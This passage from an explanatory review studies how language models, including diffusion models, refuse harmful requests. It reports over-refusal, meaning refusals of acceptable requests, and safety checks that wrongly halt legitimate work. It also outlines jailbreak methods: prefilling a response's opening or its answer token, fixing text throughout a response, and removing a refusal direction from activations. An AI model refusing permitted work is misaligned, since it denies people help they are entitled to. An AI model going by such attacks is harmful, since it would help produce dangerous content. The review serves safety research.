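It can do this at most twice per response. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the method reduced the share of harmful responses from 28.75% to 23.25% in LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% in Dream. When an attack fixed pieces of text throughout the response, the share fell from 40.5% to 34% in LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% in Dream.

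These gains are modest for LLaDA, where most of the harmful answers remained, but they show that a word or two at the right time can change the outcome without further training. On another set of 100 attacks, limiting the method to the first 2 steps left 5 harmful responses, compared with 6 for the first 8 steps and 8 for the first 64. The method had no benefit with the 64-step window, though the difference of three responses between the 2-step and 64-step windows could be chance.

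Accuracy on mathematics and news classification barely changed. Neither task resembles a harmless request that sounds dangerous, so these tests provide little evidence about over-refusal. With thresholds below 1%, the method could force a refusal word into the response to a request that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

### Is it the model or the sampling?

A diffusion model and a left-to-right model differ both in what they have learned and in how the software chooses tokens, which is called sampling. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of sampling and concludes that the sampling strategy plays a central role in safety, separate from the role of the model's learned representations.

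They also developed a signal that tracks refusal-related activations at each step of writing. In harmful responses, the activations move part of the way back towards refusal, although this is not visible in the text. They call this incomplete internal recovery. A jailbreak detector based on the signal also worked on unseen attacks, and it added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defences add.

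*DiffuGuard* supports the claim about sampling with an experiment on one model, LLaDA. Li, Nie and colleagues gave it jailbreak prompts and changed only the rule for choosing which predicted tokens to keep at each step. Attacks succeeded about 10 percentage points more often with the usual rule, which keeps the most probable predictions, than with a more random choice. Refusal and compliance words can both be probable at different positions in the same step, and the usual rule may discard the refusal word if it is slightly less probable. The more random choice also made the text less fluent.

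The effects of sampling and learning are hard to separate completely, because the usual sampling rule depends on the model's own probabilities. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) replaced LLaDA's learned predictions with exact ones for a simple artificial language and, based on the results, attributed LLaDA's behaviour to the interaction between the sampler and the model's learned confidence. The same change of rule might therefore affect another model differently.

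Some of the outcome also depends on the prompt, as in left-to-right models. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a refusal direction in LLaDA's activations. Removing it in the early steps weakened refusal most, and changes at the prompt tokens had much more effect than changes at the response tokens. A direction computed from template tokens before the user's message was also effective, although in a left-to-right model those tokens carry no information about the request.

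The direction from LLaDA had no measurable effect on Llama-3-8B, which the researchers attribute to the difference in architecture. But separately trained models may represent the same thing along different directions even if they have the same architecture, so this result doesn't show that diffusion models refuse by a different mechanism.

### Training a refusal at any position

Deep refusals are probably hard for diffusion models for the same reason they are hard for left-to-right models, because safety training rarely shows a model harmful text followed by a refusal. The order of writing probably isn't the only obstacle, since diffusion training gives a model practice at filling in every position, with text on either side.

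Jeung and colleagues supplied such examples. They masked random tokens in harmful answers and trained the models to predict the end-of-text token at each mask, while continuing to train them on safe responses. The table shows the rate of harmful responses to two attacks.

| Model and training | Start of the response supplied | Text fixed throughout the response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, original | 69.6% | 82.9% |
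| LLaDA, ordinary refusal training | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, end-of-text training | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Dream, original | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, ordinary refusal training | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, end-of-text training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

General ability changed by less than one point, and the trained models refused none of XSTest's harmless requests. That is a much better balance than Yuan and colleagues got by training Llama 3 70B to predict "sorry" at every position. However, the models and the rest of the training differ too much to attribute the difference to the end-of-text token. Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) likewise trained diffusion models to return to a safe response from intermediate steps that already contained agreeing words. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, they report much better resistance with little loss of ability.

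### How far the comparison goes

LLaDA is a better test than Dream of whether left-to-right writing causes early refusal, because Dream was built from Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. According to *MDPO* (2025), Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and Dream's diffusion training used another 580 billion. But LLaDA also learned from text that people wrote to be read from the beginning, and its refusals have the same stock opening as those of many left-to-right models. Either could explain its sensitivity to early positions.

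A controlled comparison would train two models of the same size, one from left to right and the other by masking, on the same text and refusals. Half of the example refusals could put "I can't" at the end. If the masked model's sensitive positions moved with the phrase, the examples would be responsible. If they stayed at the start, the cause would more likely be the order in which the model tends to write.

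The results also come from small models of one type. In June 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model with 26 billion parameters (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). It starts from random tokens instead of masks and refines 256 of them in parallel, according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*. A model that can replace words it has already placed may be less committed to an early "Sure" than LLaDA is, but it may also replace an early "sorry".

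## Is a spread-out refusal better than an early one?

An early refusal is better when a request is plainly harmful, because no part of the answer would be worth giving. If a request becomes harmful only in its details, deciding later or throughout the response is better, because the model can still answer the safe part. A model can also refuse in its first few words and remain able to refuse later if someone forces it to skip those words.

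### The case for deciding once

A refusal in the first sentence is clear, so the user can immediately rephrase the request or look elsewhere. It can also be as short as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is about a dozen tokens. A response that turns into a refusal on its second page takes hundreds and may already have given away something harmful.

A single decision point is also easy to adjust. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, started every response in their training data with a special token, either a refuse token for refusals or a different one for answers. The model learned to write one of these tokens first and then a matching response. The software writes the refuse token if that token's probability is above a threshold *T*. If the probability is 0.3, the model answers when *T* is 0.5 and refuses when *T* is 0.1. Developers can therefore change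 how often the model refuses without retraining it. To choose *T*, they can run the model once per test prompt and read off the first token, without generating whole responses.

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B this way and tested it on 1,379 requests, 379 of which it should have answered. Only one of the five categories it should have refused concerned safety. The others included incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. Even without a threshold, adding the tokens reduced refusals of the 379 acceptable requests from 18.2% to 13.3% and increased refusals in all five categories. Setting the threshold *T* to 0.1 made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including 22.8% of the acceptable ones.

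A separate refuse token for each category gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised their refusal rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while refusals of acceptable requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The special token did not always determine whether the model refused. With a single refuse token, the model answered anyway in 29 of the 1,048 cases where it had written that token, and it refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had written the other one. Many of the 29 answers began with a disclaimer. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, a model said it had no opinions and then explained the science.

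Putting the decision in one token also gives attackers an obvious target. Jain and colleagues point out that a user could insert the answer token at the start of a response, which is a one-token prefill. A commercial service can filter out such attempts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

More recent models also have adjustable refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company make the model refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This kind of control doesn't have to act on the first token, so the ability to adjust refusals is a weaker argument for early refusal than it was in 2024.

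### When the harm is in the details

A model that decides early whether to refuse can use only the prompt, which often leaves the user's purpose unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. Requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use.

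The table compares two policies on three invented questions about fireworks. The early policy refuses if the probability of the refuse token is above 0.5. The other policy judges what the response would contain.

| Question | Probability of the refuse token | Early policy | Whole-output policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do professional crews light fireworks from a distance? | 0.05 | Full answer | Full answer |
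| Why do some fireworks fail to light? | 0.30 | Full answer, with whatever technical detail comes up | Common causes and safety rules, without circuit values |
| Exactly what circuit would set off this charge? | 0.60 | Bare refusal | No circuit values, but advice on standards and licensed suppliers |

The policies agree on the first question and differ on the other two. Changing the early policy's threshold doesn't remove the difference, because no threshold produces a partial answer. At 0.2 it would refuse the second question outright, and at 0.7 it would answer the third in full.

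An early decision to refuse can depend heavily on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who trained models to predict "sorry") gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details of a firing circuit. o3 gave specific figures when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused in one sentence when it asked more directly how to light the material at a distance. GPT-5, which had different safety training, withheld the figures even for the engineering version. It referred the user to fire regulations and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a circuit template without numbers.

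### Rewarding the whole output

GPT-5's answer comes from a training method called safe completion. As in deliberative alignment, the model first learns to reason about written safety rules. But it chooses between three kinds of response instead of two: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

Reinforcement learning then scores the finished response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

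r = h × s

A response can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal has *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, so it scores 0.1. A refusal with good alternatives might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.5 and score 0.5. A complete but dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and scores 0.

The formula is less strict than the stated aim of being as helpful as possible within the safety rules. An answer with a minor violation might have *s* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.9. Their product is 0.63, which is higher than the result for the refusal with alternatives. How well the method works therefore depends on how much the safety score penalizes small violations.

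Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt. The first was a controlled comparison of two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though these models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

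People who judged responses to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing OpenAI's rules, broadly agreed with the automatic graders:

| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completion | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

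In the controlled pair, safe completion also cut by a third the share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe. This is better evidence of a drop in serious failures than a breakdown of only the unsafe responses by severity. For example, on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but a model could lower this percentage just by adding many mild failures.

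The design of the automatic helpfulness scores also somewhat favours the new method. On malicious prompts, the controlled model gained more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale, but a bare refusal gets the lowest score even when it is appropriate.

Safe completion judges the whole response, but the model can still decide early how to respond. In the fireworks case, GPT-5 settled on its approach in its chain of thought, and its reply began "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions". The rules also still base one decision on the prompt alone. If a user states an intention to cause harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise be allowed to give.

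In theory, training should still affect later tokens if a general answer stays safe until it includes a dangerous detail, because by Young's argument training acts on tokens that can change the reward. The experiments compare only finished responses, so they don't show where training changed the model's predictions or whether the model would recover from a harmful prefill.

### Use in 2026

Judging the output appears to have become standard at OpenAI, which used safe completion in all the GPT-5 models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main test of disallowed content measures whether the output breaks the rules, and the jailbreak test measures whether the output meaningfully helps someone cause harm, so a model can pass either without refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

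Models still refuse some requests outright. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An early refusal remains the simpler choice when even a partial answer could help an attacker.

### What users prefer

In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), participants rated four styles of denial across two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. They found brief, unexplained denials the most frustrating and the least useful and appropriate, and generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

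*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also tested partial answers. Each of 480 participants judged eight responses to neutrally worded requests, imagining a harmless motive for half of them and a malicious one for the other half. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be writing a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The responses were direct refusals, refusals with reasons, redirections, partial answers or full answers.

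Users liked partial answers more than any other alternative to a full answer. Compared with full answers, partial answers lowered positive ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as direct refusals did. But across nine models, partial answers were less common than other kinds of refusal, and Li and colleagues classified only 4% of their 3,200 responses as partial compliance. Reward models often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal, so training with these reward models could discourage the kind of refusal users prefer.

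These preferences are a poor guide to safety. Participants liked full answers best even when they imagined having a malicious motive, and they reacted worse to refusals when imagining that motive than when imagining a harmless one. They were also playing a role and reading single responses written in advance, so the study can't show how people react when a real conversation changes course.

Partial answers can also be misleading. Zheng and colleagues defined them as deliberately vague responses that seem cooperative without stating a refusal. When Karen told Vicky that her mother had asked her to watch the play, Vicky could infer the refusal, but a chatbot's user may not realise that the model has left something out.

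This problem came up in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Users described direct refusals as shaming and said softer ones, which redirected the conversation, could also feel like a sudden loss of support. One user called soft refusals "camouflage" and preferred hard ones because they were "easy to identify".

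Several participants wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. One had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. A question would have cleared up the misunderstanding and postponed the decision about whether to refuse until he had explained himself.

The study is small, and only 13 of the surveyed users had themselves been refused when seeking support. The survey's scenarios came from news reports and Reddit and were mostly about bad experiences. The study shows what can go wrong with each style, but not how often.

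### Gentle wording and continuing control

All three user studies examine the content of refusals and how people experience them, not whether the model could still have changed its decision. A model can apologise, explain and offer alternatives even though its first token settled the outcome, and a model that opens with a blunt "I can't" may be very hard to push into complying later.

| | Outcome depends on the opening | Model can still return to refusing |
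|---|---|---|
| Blunt wording | A stock refusal that a short prefill overturns | The same stock refusal after training on recovery examples |
| Gentle wording | Reasons and alternatives that follow an early decision | Reasons and alternatives, with a return to refusing if harmful text appears |

*Safe completion* mainly changes what a response contains, and its effect on control is unknown. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more clearly changes only the wording. It is designed to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Even if it works perfectly, the model may be no more likely to recover after beginning a harmful response.

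Developers can therefore word refusals to help users, and test control separately by inserting harmful text. A pleasant explanation doesn't show that a model will pass this test.

### The cost of stopping halfway

A model that keeps checking its response will sometimes stop in the middle. Suppose 1,000 people ask borderline questions, and 50 of the answers would turn harmful at token 300. Refusing all 1,000 at the start would deny 950 people a useful answer. Checking throughout could give those people their answers, but the model would write 15,000 tokens for the 50 responses it has to stop, and some of those 50 users might read harmful text before it stops. This is probably a good trade if the harm is mild, but probably not if a single leaked detail could help someone build a weapon.

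Stopping can also hurt the user. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, one person became angry and sad when a chatbot stopped talking about a subject, and compared it to losing a friend. A professional said that just giving a crisis number could seem like the AI was hanging up. Someone in distress might find an early, explained limit easier to accept than a warm conversation that suddenly turns impersonal.

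Developers can reduce these drawbacks by holding back text until it passes a check, though the user has to wait longer. A reasoning model can also reverse its decision in its chain of thought before the user sees a reply. And a model can state the limits of its response at the start, as GPT-5 did in its fireworks answer, so the user knows what to expect while the model continues to check the details.

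Interruptions matter more when a model is carrying out a task than when it is writing an answer, because they can leave the work half finished. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.
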